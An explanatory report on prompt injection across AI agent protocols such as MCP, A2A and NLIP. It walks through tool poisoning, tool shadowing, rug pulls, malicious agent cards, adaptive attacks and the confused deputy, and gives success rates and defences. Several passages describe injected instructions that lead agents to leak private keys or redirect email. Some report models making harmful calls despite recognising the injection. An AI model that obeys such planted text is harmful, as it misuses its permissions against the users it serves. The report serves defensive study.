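If both sides need a model to interpret messages, they pay to run it for every message. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) proposes Agora, a protocol that reserves plain language for rare requests. If the travel assistant started asking the airline for flight changes hundreds of times a day, those requests would no longer be made in plain language.

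1. The two agents handle the first requests in ordinary language, with a model at each end.
2. Once the requests become frequent, the agents negotiate a protocol document, a written description of the format they will use from then on.
3. Each agent's model writes a routine, a piece of ordinary code that produces or processes messages in that format.
4. Later messages identify the protocol document, and the routines handle them without calling a model.
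5. If a routine fails or a request does not fit the format, the agents go back to using their models.

In a simulated network of 100 agents, negotiating a message format and writing code for it cost about a fifth as much as using plain language for every exchange. The agents have to do this work before they save anything, so the saving depends on repeated exchanges. A passenger's assistant that contacts an airline twice a year would gain little unless it could reuse a protocol document that other agents had already settled.

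Agora could also reduce exposure to prompt injection, since a routine that copies a flight number from one field to another runs without a model that could follow injected instructions. But a model writes the routine's code from a protocol document supplied by another party, so a malicious document could affect every later exchange that uses the routine.

*Normalized API for AI Agents Calling Tools (N-ACT)* (Rosenberg and White, 2025), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), relies on people to settle the format in advance. It proposes two additions to an existing API, one that lists tools and one that runs them. Outputs can be complex, but inputs can only be strings, whole numbers, true-or-false values or items from a fixed list, because simpler inputs leave a model less room for error.

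Rosenberg and White want the agent's designer to choose its tools before anyone uses it. The designer can store and rewrite the tool descriptions, and so control all the natural-language instructions the agent receives. The API's owner would have to issue a new version number before changing any part of a tool's definition. They want these rules mainly for accuracy and consistent behaviour, but the rules would also stop an API's owner from slipping new text into a description the designer had already approved. The rules would not protect against malicious instructions in the free text that tools return.

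The draft expired in April 2026 and was never a standard. Part of its comparison with MCP is out of date, because Rosenberg and White contrasted N-ACT, which has no sessions, with MCP, which had them until July.

### What encryption and authentication establish

Encryption stops outsiders from reading a message in transit or changing it unnoticed. Authentication establishes which organisation or account is at the other end. ECMA-430 requires encryption in any deployed system and lets either side ask for authentication, while ECMA-434 adds a choice of security profiles for systems in production. A2A requires encrypted connections in production, and an agent card can specify how callers must log in. Version 1.0 of A2A also supports signed cards, which the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* describes as a way to verify an agent's identity.

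None of this shows that a message is harmless. If a stranger has written an instruction in a free-text field of a booking, the airline's genuine agent can include it in a reply, and encryption only prevents the reply from being altered on the way.

The NLIP Project's *NLIP Security Guidelines and Best Practices* (2025), a working draft written before Ecma adopted the standard, scores each threat by multiplying its likelihood by its impact. Both are rated from one to five, based on judgement rather than measured rates. Prompt injection gets four for likelihood and five for impact. Its score of 20 is in the "High" category, tied with data governance failures and above the other 13 threats on the list.

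The same guidelines rate the coupling between prompt injection and NLIP as "Weak". The rating measures how closely the remedy belongs in guidance about NLIP, not how serious the threat is. According to the draft, the coupling is weak because prompt injection affects every kind of agent interface and NLIP mainly transports the manipulated content. The same attack does work over MCP and A2A, but a protocol also determines how much free text a service has to accept, and NLIP requires every program to support free text.

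The draft rates the coupling between NLIP and malicious replies from other agents as medium, because schemas can help to constrain messages. Its first recommendation is a predefined schema that specifies the allowed fields, formats and ranges of values. In its example, a booking confirmation has an added field that tells the receiving agent to transfer $500. A strict schema would reject that field, but it would offer much less protection against a malicious NLIP reply in ordinary English, where the same instruction could be one more sentence in a valid text message. For plain-language messages, the draft recommends a classifier that looks for suspicious content and a check that the message fits the current task, both of which have to interpret the text.

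## Why text from another component can act as an instruction

A protocol can deliver a message intact and establish who sent it, but the receiving model still determines which parts to act on. It does this in the same computation that processes everything else in its context window, so a sentence from a web page, a booking record or another agent can have the same effect as a command from the user.

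### What the next action depends on

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, write an agent's context at step t as the user's task plus everything the agent has done and seen so far:

```
H_t = (T, A_1 ... A_(t-1), O_1 ... O_(t-1))
A_t ~ π( · | H_t )
```

T is the user's task. Each A is an action, such as a tool call, and each O is an observation, which is what the tools returned. The model, π, draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on all of H_t. The context also includes the system prompt and the tool descriptions, which this notation leaves out.

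In the bank example, T is the request to summarise the month's transactions. A_1 fetches them, and O_1 is the returned list, including the attacker's text in the reference field. The model then chooses A_2 based on T, A_1 and O_1. Without the attacker's one-cent payment, O_1 would be a different text and A_2 would come from a different distribution, even with the same user, model and software.

The attacker needs a text that makes the desired tool call likely enough. Hofer and colleagues treat finding this text as an optimisation problem in which the attacker keeps the rest of the context fixed and searches for the injected text that maximises the probability of a target output. The injected text also stays in the context, because O_1 is part of H_2, H_3 and every later context in the run. An injection that has no effect at one step may therefore still work at the next.

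He, Zhu and colleagues distinguish two ways observations influence actions. In ordinary work, the user's task is the reason for an action, and observations supply facts and values for it, such as a flight number. In an attack, the observation supplies the reason as well. The difference is easiest to see when the attack needs a tool that the task does not, such as a payment tool when the user asked for a summary, and harder when the attacker only changes a value in a call the agent was going to make anyway.

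### Role markers as learned cues

A model has to learn during training what the role markers in its context mean. But in the training data, text inside the user markers tends to sound like a user, so the model could learn to rely on the wording instead of the markers.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured which cue matters more. They wrapped each of a set of ordinary web passages in the markers for five roles in turn: system, user, tool output, the model's private reasoning and its answers. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the role from the model's internal activations. Since the passages were the same for every role, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers.

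Next, they applied the classifier to 200 real conversations in each of four open-weight models. They put the users' messages inside tool-output markers, as in a typical injection. The classifier still gave the messages a 76–88% probability of being user text, depending on the model, and at most a 20% probability of being tool output. The wording influenced these probabilities far more than the markers did.

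This measurement also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a secret file while it summarised a web page. The command was always the same, but the text around it varied and sometimes falsely stated that the user had written the command. Attempts succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the command registered least strongly as user text, and 70% in the group where it registered most strongly.

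That correlation could partly reflect framings that were persuasive for other reasons. A separate experiment gives better evidence of causation. Ye and colleagues added fabricated reasoning to harmful requests, written in the style of the target model's own reasoning, and the models complied 61% of the time. When the researchers reworded the reasoning to remove the style but keep the argument, the rate fell to 10%.

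The classifier results cover only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may separate roles better. But the fabricated reasoning also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 models in 17–52% of cases, so the weakness was not limited to open-weight models.

### When a request and an injection use the same words

An agent that reads bank statements could, in principle, refuse to act on any instruction in a tool result, but a service agent cannot refuse every instruction in the messages it receives. If the airline's agent ignored every instruction from other people's agents, it would never change a booking.

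Suppose the airline's agent receives this message from the travel assistant:

> Please move booking QX7T4M to Friday morning and send the new itinerary to lisbon-trip@mail.example.

The passenger may have asked for both things, or may have asked only for the new flight, with the assistant picking up the email address from a conference web page that a stranger had edited. The message is identical in both cases, so a filter that checks only the message will either block an honest request or let the injection through. More training would not fix this, because the message does not show which case it is. The airline would have to find that out another way, such as from a record of where the address came from or by asking the passenger to confirm. It could also avoid the problem by sending itineraries only to the address on file.

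An agent in the middle makes this worse by rewriting what it passes on. The text on the conference page may have looked suspicious, for example by addressing AI agents directly or being invisible to human visitors. Those signs disappear when the assistant's model rewrites the text as part of a polite sentence. The text can also end up labelled as the user's, as with A2A's message roles. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem when coding agents delegate tasks. If Ye and colleagues are right about wording, phrasing the message as a user's request also gives the text more authority.

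*Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Perplexity's response to a US government request for information, describes a more general version of the problem. Text that one model generates can become another's prompt, so when agents exchange intermediate results, one may trigger another's actions "without a clear chain of authorization".

### Ranking instructions by source

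One response is to train models to give different sources different levels of authority. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares a language model to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with full access to the machine. Operating systems normally restrict what less trusted programs can do. The paper proposes that models similarly learn to defer to the more privileged instruction when two conflict.

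Later work has added more levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five, from highest to lowest:

1. the platform's rules
2. the developer's system prompt
3. settings for the individual user
4. the user's message
5. data and tool outputs

This gives ten pairs of levels, and the model has to learn which level takes priority in each pair. If two instructions are compatible, it should follow both.

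That last rule doesn't stop many injections, because they don't conflict with anything. An agent can send the itinerary to an extra address and still move the flight. Ye and colleagues describe the purpose of the tool role as a stricter policy, under which the model should treat tool output as information and never as instructions. This would cover the bank statement if the model recognised the text as tool output.

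Neither the user level nor the tool-output level suits a message from the travel assistant to the airline's agent. If the airline treats the message as a user's, any text that the assistant copied from a web page gets a user's authority. If it treats the message as tool output under the stricter policy, the agent should not act on it at all. The airline can still use a hierarchy to rank its refund rules above anything a caller writes. But the hierarchy ranks whole messages, so it can't give an injected phrase less authority than the rest of the message.

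### Delimiters and classifiers

Other defences try to make outside text easier for the model to recognise, or to catch attacks before the model reads them. Spotlighting uses special delimiters to mark which text the model should trust. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model is less likely to lose track of it. Both change only the prompt, so they are easy to add, but they work only if the model responds to the cue as intended.

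An injection classifier is a separate model that reads text and flags likely attacks. Most are small language models trained on both harmless prompts and known injections. PromptArmor instead asks an ordinary language model to find and remove injected instructions. Service agents are difficult for both kinds of filter because a legitimate request, like an injection, is an instruction to an AI system from someone outside the company. A classifier strict enough to catch most injections would probably block many legitimate requests.

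Defences and models may also learn to recognise familiar attacks without getting much better at recognising where text came from. He, Zhu and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo with no added defence. A well-known type of attack that tells the model to ignore its instructions succeeded in 1.5% of cases, while one that posed as an important message from the user succeeded in 33.0%. They suspect that the model had learned to resist the first type because it appeared so often in training data. Spotlighting did not help on average. Across their four types of fixed attack, the success rate was 18.3% with spotlighting and 16.9% with no defence.

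MELON, another defence, checks the agent's behaviour instead of the text. It runs the model a second time on the same tool results, but replaces the user's request with a request to summarise those results. If both runs produce the same tool call, MELON attributes the call to the tool results rather than to the user.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

Many of these defences did well in their developers' tests, which mostly used fixed sets of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who could adapt. Seven used prompting, training or filtering to stop injections. Two used information hidden from the attacker to check for signs of injection. The rest mainly targeted jailbreaks or covered both jailbreaks and injections.

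An attacking program proposed versions of a malicious text, tried them on the defended system, scored the results and used the best versions to produce the next round. Depending on the defence, the program used the model's gradients, reinforcement learning, or a search in which a language model rewrote earlier attempts. More than 500 people also took part in an online attack competition.

| Defence | Method | Success of adapted attacks |
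|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Delimiters | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeated user request | over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training against injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | over 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Second run without the user's request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Many of the successful texts presented the attacker's action as a routine policy or as a step the agent had to complete before finishing the user's task, with no obvious attempt to override anything. An attacker who knew MELON's design could write an injection that took effect only when the model was not summarising.

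On a subset of scenarios, the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The participants found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting alone.

These rates measure what a determined attacker can achieve, not how often real attacks succeed. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, and their search against the classifiers had access to each classifier's confidence score. An attacker who edits a web page usually gets much less feedback. The tests also used different benchmarks, so the table does not rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attackers. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an industry brief from the Frontier Model Forum, similarly recommends classifiers as one layer of defence but warns against relying on detection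 alone.

### Testing what caused a tool call

AttriGuard, like MELON, runs the agent twice, but it keeps the user's task in both runs and weakens the outside text instead.

1. The agent proposes a tool call, and AttriGuard holds it back.
2. A language model rewrites the observations so that they keep their facts but sound less like commands. An order to send a report becomes a statement that, according to the text, someone should send the report. A stricter setting also weakens any reasons the text gives for acting.
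3. The agent chooses its next action again, with the same task and past actions but the rewritten observations.
4. If the same call appears, AttriGuard executes the original. If the agent calls the same tool with different values, another model judges whether the original call fits the user's task. If the tool does not appear at all, AttriGuard blocks the call and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

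The quantity that this procedure approximates is the control effect of the observations on a call c:

```
CE(c) = log p(c | H) - log p(c | H0)
```

H is the real context, and H0 is the same context with observations that inform the agent but do not direct it. Suppose the agent would make a booking change with probability 0.90 in H and 0.85 in H0. The control effect is about 0.06, so the user's task explains the call. If the probability of a payment to a stranger is 0.90 in H but 0.01 in H0, the effect is 4.5, and the outside text is probably the cause. These probabilities are not usually available from commercial models, so AttriGuard only checks whether the agent still makes the call in the second run.

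On AgentDojo, AttriGuard reduced the success rate of four types of fixed attack to zero or nearly zero on all four models tested. With no attack present, the share of tasks completed rose from 57.6% to 67.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell from 59.8% to 54.3% on Llama 3.3 70B. The average time per task roughly tripled, from 11 to 32 seconds on Gemini and from 14 to 41 seconds on Llama.

He, Zhu and colleagues also adapted the search attack from *The Attacker Moves Second* and gave it a description of each defence and feedback on what the defence had blocked. They allowed 200 attempts on each of 61 test cases. This table shows the share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded:

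| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 52.5% | 55.7% |
| PromptArmor | 29.5% | 41.0% |
| MELON | 82.0% | not tested |
| MetaSecAlign | not tested | 24.6% |
| AttriGuard | 6.6% | 9.8% |

AttriGuard did much better than the others, and allowing 500 attempts on Gemini did not raise the attack's success rate. But this attack may have been weaker than the original by Nasr and colleagues. It succeeded against MetaSecAlign in 24.6% of cases, whereas theirs succeeded in 96%, so AttriGuard might do worse against their version. The adaptive test also used AttriGuard's stricter setting, while the task-completion figures above come from the normal one. On GPT-4.1-mini, the stricter setting reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by about three percentage points.

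Every successful attack on AttriGuard worked because the attacker's goal looked like a reasonable part of the user's task. The attacker wanted the agent to visit a particular website, and the injected text only had to mention that the site had more information. An agent looking for information might visit the site anyway, so the call still appeared in the second run.

For a similar reason, He, Zhu and colleagues excluded cases in which the user lets outside content decide what to do, such as a request to complete a to-do list that an attacker can edit. Such requests were the easiest to attack in Ma and colleagues' tests. The causal test is little help with them, because the user authorised the agent to follow the text.

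AttriGuard also assumes that the user's task is trustworthy, which limits its use in a service agent. If the airline treats the assistant's message as the task, the stranger's email address is part of T in both runs, so the call to send the itinerary passes the test. The test would make more sense inside the travel assistant, before it sends the message, because the conference page is still an observation there. AttriGuard could rewrite the page and check whether the assistant would still include the address.

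### Current models and repeated attempts

Model developers publish some injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 has some of the lowest attack success rates so far. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. For coding agents tested with 200 adaptive attack attempts per scenario, Digital Applied (2026) cites a success rate of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since released a newer model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

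Comparing companies is harder. VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 presented Anthropic as the only developer publishing such numbers. Outside tests, such as the public competition that included Gemini 2.5 Pro, compare models from several companies under the same conditions, but the models in that competition are no longer current. In December 2025, OpenAI said that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

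Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but the true rate could be above zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of a larger set, a success rate of up to about 2.3% in that set would be consistent with the result at the 95% confidence level. The result is weaker evidence about attacks that differ from those tested.

The number of attempts matters even more. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

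```
1 - (1 - p)^k
```

According to VentureBeat, a single attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the rate was still zero after 200 attempts, so the rate for one kind of agent may be a poor guide to the rate for another.

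At 17.8% per attempt, the formula predicts an 86% chance of success after ten attempts and almost certain success after 200. The measured rate was lower, probably because some scenarios were easy to attack and others resisted nearly every attempt. This makes it hard to extrapolate from a single figure. Opus 5's rate was 2.0% after 15 attempts. If those attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each had about a 0.13% chance, and 1,000 attempts would succeed about 74% of the time. If the successes came from a few weak scenarios, 1,000 attempts might do little better than 15. Measuring the rate at several numbers of attempts would help distinguish these cases.

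An attacker can easily retry against a service agent that accepts messages from any caller. For example, they can send the airline's agent thousands of slightly different requests and see from the replies which ones got further. An attacker who plants text on a web page may have to wait for an agent to read it and may never learn what happened, although one page can reach many agents.

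## Instructions hidden in tool descriptions and agent cards

A calling agent reads tool descriptions before it calls any service. Whoever runs a service usually writes its descriptions, and can therefore use them to influence the agent's plan without waiting for the agent to open a web page or a bank statement.

Suppose the travel assistant is connected to two MCP servers, the airline's and one from an unknown developer that offers a currency converter. The model has both servers' tool descriptions in its context whenever the passenger makes a request. It can't ignore all the instructions in them, because some are useful. For example, the airline's description of `change_booking` says to call `search_flights` first. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui et al., 2025), a study of agents that use several tools, notes that even popular, harmless tools have descriptions that instruct the model to always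 use them.

### Hidden instructions and tool shadowing

The term "tool poisoning", for malicious instructions in a tool's description, comes from *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) by the security company Invariant Labs. Its researchers built a tool that added two numbers and had a free-text parameter for a note, and they connected it to Cursor, a coding agent.

1. Cursor loaded the tool's description. Hidden in it were instructions to read a configuration file and a private login key, and to pass their contents as the note.
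2. The user asked Cursor to add two numbers.
3. The model read the files and copied their contents into the note. The description also instructed it to distract the user with an explanation of the arithmetic.
4. The tool call, which satisfied the schema, sent the contents to the attacker's server.

In a second experiment, the researchers also connected Cursor to a trusted server with a tool for sending emails. The adding tool's description now claimed that the email tool would fail unless every message went to a certain address. When the user asked Cursor to email someone else, it sent the message to the attacker's address instead.

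Invariant Labs calls this tool shadowing. The agent never has to call the malicious tool, so the log can show only calls to trusted tools. The attack works because the model reads all the tool descriptions in one context, and nothing limits a description's influence to its own tool. The agent becomes a confused deputy, using its own permissions on the attacker's behalf. In the travel example, the currency converter's description could get the assistant to send itineraries to a stranger.

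### How often poisoned descriptions work

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested tool poisoning on a larger scale, using 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. Each test case added one poisoned tool to a server's real ones, gave a model an ordinary request and recorded the tool calls it produced. An attack counted as successful only if the model used a legitimate tool to do what the attacker wanted. Across 1,348 cases and 20 model settings, the average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini.

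| Effect of the poisoned description | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Changes a value in a legitimate call, such as an email's recipient | 46.7% |
| Adds a harmful action when the user asks for what the poisoned tool offers | 36.7% |
| Adds a harmful action when the user asks for something else, such as a new file | 26.7% |

Changing a value probably worked best because the agent still called the tool that the user's request required. Models rarely recognised the attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases. In 18.9% of the attacks that the benchmark counts as failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself. In practice, that call would go to the attacker's server.

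Wang and colleagues also took malicious instructions from InjecAgent, a benchmark that puts them in tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions. On the model Qwen3-8B, these instructions succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the purpose-built descriptions. The researchers suggest this is because a tool result is the newest text in the context, while a description is one of many and has to specify when the model should act. Their effective descriptions combined a trigger, an action and a plausible reason. A filter developed for injections in tool results may therefore do poorly on descriptions.

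In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested newer models and executed their tool calls. They ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models in 11 agent frameworks, plus OpenAI's API without a framework. Each agent had access to a legitimate server, a malicious server and a file containing a planted secret, and a separate web server recorded any data sent to it. Attacks succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 valid runs, or 22.9%. The planted secret reached the recording server in 255 of the successful runs. Many of the others counted as successes because the agent made the attacker's call, although the tool it called was a dummy that sent nothing.

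| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The framework mattered much less than the model. Attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time in nine of the 12 configurations, and none of the frameworks checked descriptions for malicious content. With Pydantic AI, attacks succeeded 16.6% of the time, mostly because it does not load two tools with the same name. This blocked 14 scenarios in which the malicious server reused the name of a legitimate tool.

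In MCPTox, more capable models were often easier to attack, but the results for the newest Claude models show that capability and resistance can improve together. Even so, in four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the prompt injection but still made the harmful call. Shaikh and Montaruli also used fixed attacks based on published techniques, which the models may have encountered in training. An attacker can instead search for more effective descriptions. In *MCP-ITP* (2026), one language model repeatedly rewrites a poisoned tool while a second judges whether it looks malicious and a third judges whether it works. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a success rate of 84.2% for this method.

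### What users and scanners can catch

Many applications ask users to approve a server when they first connect it, and some ask again before each call. In the experiment with the adding tool, Cursor asked for confirmation, but its dialog hid the full input, including the stolen key. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) found a milder version of this problem in Claude Desktop and Cline, which display every parameter but make users scroll sideways to read long values. Five of the seven clients in that study did not check descriptions for malicious content before loading them.

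*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026) compares what reaches the model with what a user can see on an approval screen. All eight attack techniques delivered their text to the model's context, and four evaded a simple keyword filter. Only one was also invisible to the user, because it used Unicode characters that ordinary fonts don't display but that a model still receives. An approval screen could expose these characters by showing a placeholder for each one, or the client could reject any description that contains them.

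Rashidi did not test whether models follow the invisible text. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, an attack that relied on Unicode encoding failed in all 209 valid runs, so hiding an instruction this way may also make it less effective. But the two studies may have used different characters.

A user could have spotted the other seven attacks only by reading every description and parameter in full. Automated scanning reduces that work, and Invariant Labs released a scanner ten days after its first report (Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025)). Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that looks for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and unusually long descriptions. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine only mentioned another tool on the same server, as the airline's description does.

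Poisoned descriptions seem to be rare in MCP's official registry. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the source code of 14,353 servers listed there and found no overt tool poisoning. But the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories, and it would miss disguised instructions and any description that a server supplies only while running.

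### Descriptions that change after approval

In a rug pull, a server shows a harmless tool description until the user approves the tool, then replaces the description with a malicious one. MCP lets servers announce that their tools have changed, but the announcement only prompts the client to fetch the new list. Rashidi tested a tool that changed after approval and found that nothing in the protocol forced the client to ask the user for approval again.

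Invariant Labs recommends pinning, which works like this:

1. When the user approves a tool, the client computes a hash of its definition. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the text does.
2. Each time the client receives the tool list, it computes the hashes again and compares them with the stored ones.
3. If a hash has changed, the client blocks the tool until the user approves the new definition, preferably with the changes highlighted.

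Pinning needs no language model and detects any change in wording, however well disguised. But it doesn't show whether a change is harmful, and it preserves a description that was malicious from the start.

If alerts are too frequent, users may approve them without reading. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked the official registry for 89 days and found that 3.3% of servers changed their description within 30 days. At that rate, a user with ten servers would get an alert about once every three months. But these were short summaries of whole servers, and the tool descriptions that a model reads may change more often, since one server can have dozens.

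Over longer periods, changes are common. Of the 8,900 servers Kraishan examined that had published more than one version, 40.6% had changed their description or something else they advertised while keeping the same identifiers. More worryingly, 370 servers had moved their remote address to a different host under the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but users can't use the registry to distinguish them from a takeover. The registry also doesn't store tool definitions, so users can't look up how those have changed.

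A server can also change what a tool does without changing its description, which pinning would miss. *ProbeID* (2026) compares a tool's behaviour with an earlier reference. In simulated rug pulls across 16 tasks, this reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. On real tools, it caught only three of seven changes, mainly because it had too few recorded tests of the others.

There is little agreement about who should make these checks. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, all of which declined to treat the behaviour as a vulnerability. The maintainers of MCP's software library said the application running the agent should review tool calls. The developers of LangChain, a popular agent framework, said their library was meant to pass on information unchanged. Microsoft and deepset, the company behind the Haystack framework, said they treat connected servers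 as trusted. In practice, this leaves the checks to whoever builds or configures the agent.

### Descriptions written to win selection

A tool description can influence an agent without containing an obvious command. Li and colleagues gave an agent a Google search tool and a competing search tool whose description advertised fast responses. The model, Qwen2.5, chose the competing tool for all 30 test queries.

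They then automated the process with a program that measured which descriptions a model preferred, had another model rewrite the best ones to emphasise particular strengths, and repeated the test. In most cases, the model chose the tool with the rewritten description more than half the time. That is modest evidence on its own, because random choice between two tools would give about half. Llama 3.1 was the least affected and tended to pick whichever tool came first in the list. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) describes a related attack, ToolHijacker, that treats writing the malicious documentation as an optimisation problem.

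A malicious tool can also be presented as a helper for a legitimate one. LangChain's YouTube search tool takes a comma-separated list as input, and Li and colleagues built a tool that was described as preparing this list. The agent called the malicious tool before each search, so the tool could copy the user's query to an attacker's server or replace the search terms to promote disinformation. In another test, agents called a tool to look up companies' stock symbols even when the model already knew them.

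To measure how widely this works, the researchers wrote a program called Chord, which generated malicious helpers for 66 real tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, another agent framework. Chord tested each tool five times with a helper designed to run before it and five times with one designed to run after it. It counted a tool as vulnerable if any test succeeded.

| Result | Vulnerable tools |
|---|---|
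| The agent called the malicious helper alongside the real tool | 50 of 66 |
| The helper obtained data related to the real tool's task | 48 of 66 |
| The helper corrupted the real tool's input or output | 45 of 66 |

One success in five is a lenient threshold, but many attacks succeeded more often. When the helper was designed to run first, the agent called it in all five tests for at least half of the tools in the first row. The experiments used GPT-4o, so current models might do better.

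Li and colleagues tried four existing defences on ten of the tools, and none reliably stopped the attacks. Spotlighting and an injection detector were of little use because the helpers returned ordinary data without instructions. A filter that removed unnecessary tools worked best, but it sometimes also removed the tool the user needed. Pinning would not help either, because the attacks don't require the descriptions to change.

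*Weighing the Envelope* also describes TRUSTDESC, a proposal to generate a tool's description automatically from its code. This could remove exaggerated claims and references to other tools. However, it requires the code, which a calling agent normally can't access when the tool runs on someone else's server.

### Malicious agent cards

An A2A agent card also contains free text that can influence a calling agent's choices. *Safeguarding AI Agents*, a post by Fu, Chen and colleagues on the blog of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examines a sample application from Google. When the application starts, it fetches the cards of the agents it can delegate to and adds their details to its model's main instructions. This puts text from other companies in the part of the context that normally holds the developer's rules.

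In the first case, the attacker targets the client by putting an instruction to run system commands in a card field meant for example requests. If the client copies that field into its prompt, the model may follow the instruction before the client sends the other agent any task. A client could reduce this risk by leaving out the examples and keeping the rest of the card out of its main instructions, but it would still need some description of each agent to decide where to send work.

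In their second case, an attacker could imitate the airline by copying its card, keeping the name and skills almost the same, and changing the address. The travel assistant would then send the passenger's booking details, and possibly login credentials, to the attacker. An injection filter would find nothing, because the card need not contain any instructions. Ordinary software can prevent this more reliably than a model by allowing only addresses that the user or developer has already approved. Signed cards can also help expose an imitation.

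Cards can change after approval, just as tool descriptions can. Each card has a version number, but the A2A software that Fu and colleagues examined, which predates version 1.0 of the protocol, did not compare versions or warn about changes. A client would have to fetch the card again to notice an update, and a dishonest provider could change the card without changing its version number. Comparing hashes of the whole card would still detect the change. Fu and colleagues present both cases as illustrations and report no success rates, so there is less evidence about how often malicious cards work than about how often malicious tool descriptions do.

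## Instructions sent to a service inside a request

A service that accepts requests in plain language usually acts on them with its own credentials. The airline's agent, for example, can open every booking because it has to serve every passenger. Someone with no access to the booking API may still be able to use it by sending the agent the right request, or getting another agent to send it.

### The confused deputy

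The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper about an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

1. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, recorded usage statistics in a file in a system directory. Staff gave the compiler permission to write to files in that directory.
2. The company kept its billing records in the same directory.
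3. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file.
4. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write to that file. It did, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and no way to indicate to the operating system which one it was using. Hardy explains that checking the file name would not have solved this, because users had good reasons to send output to other directories, and some might have had legitimate access to the system directory. A list of forbidden names would have needed updating whenever staff added a sensitive file.

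Hardy's answer was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A user without access to the billing records could not give the compiler a capability for them.

The airline's agent is in the same position as the compiler. Its credential covers every booking, while a passenger has authority over only one or two. If a caller asks it to cancel a stranger's booking, the API checks the agent's credential, finds it valid and cancels the booking. The model has read the request correctly, and the request looks like any other cancellation.

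*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a real case of this kind. A company's public chatbot passed order numbers to a lookup function that never checked who was asking. The chatbot gave out other customers' email addresses and shipping details to anyone who supplied an order number. The numbers followed a predictable pattern and the company did not limit requests, so an attacker could try them in sequence.

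A language model also gives the caller more influence than Hardy's compiler did. The compiler's users could choose only a file name, but the wording of a request to the airline can affect which operation the agent runs and every value in it.

### Hostile callers and honest callers

A malicious request can come from a hostile caller who wrote it on purpose, or from an honest caller that read it elsewhere and forwarded it, like the travel assistant that copied a stranger's email address from a conference page. If a hostile caller has to log in, the airline can limit the agent to that person's own bookings, so the attacker gains little. But an honest assistant logs in on behalf of the victim, so under the same limit a forwarded request can do anything the victim could.

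The attacker can also store text in the service's own records, for example through a review form, and wait until an honest user's request causes the agent to read it.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian compared direct requests with stored text in TicketOracle, a concert-ticket application they built. Its assistant had one tool, which fetched any web address the model supplied. The same machine ran an administrative interface that could list and delete users. This interface accepted connections only from that machine, so an outsider could reach it only through the assistant.

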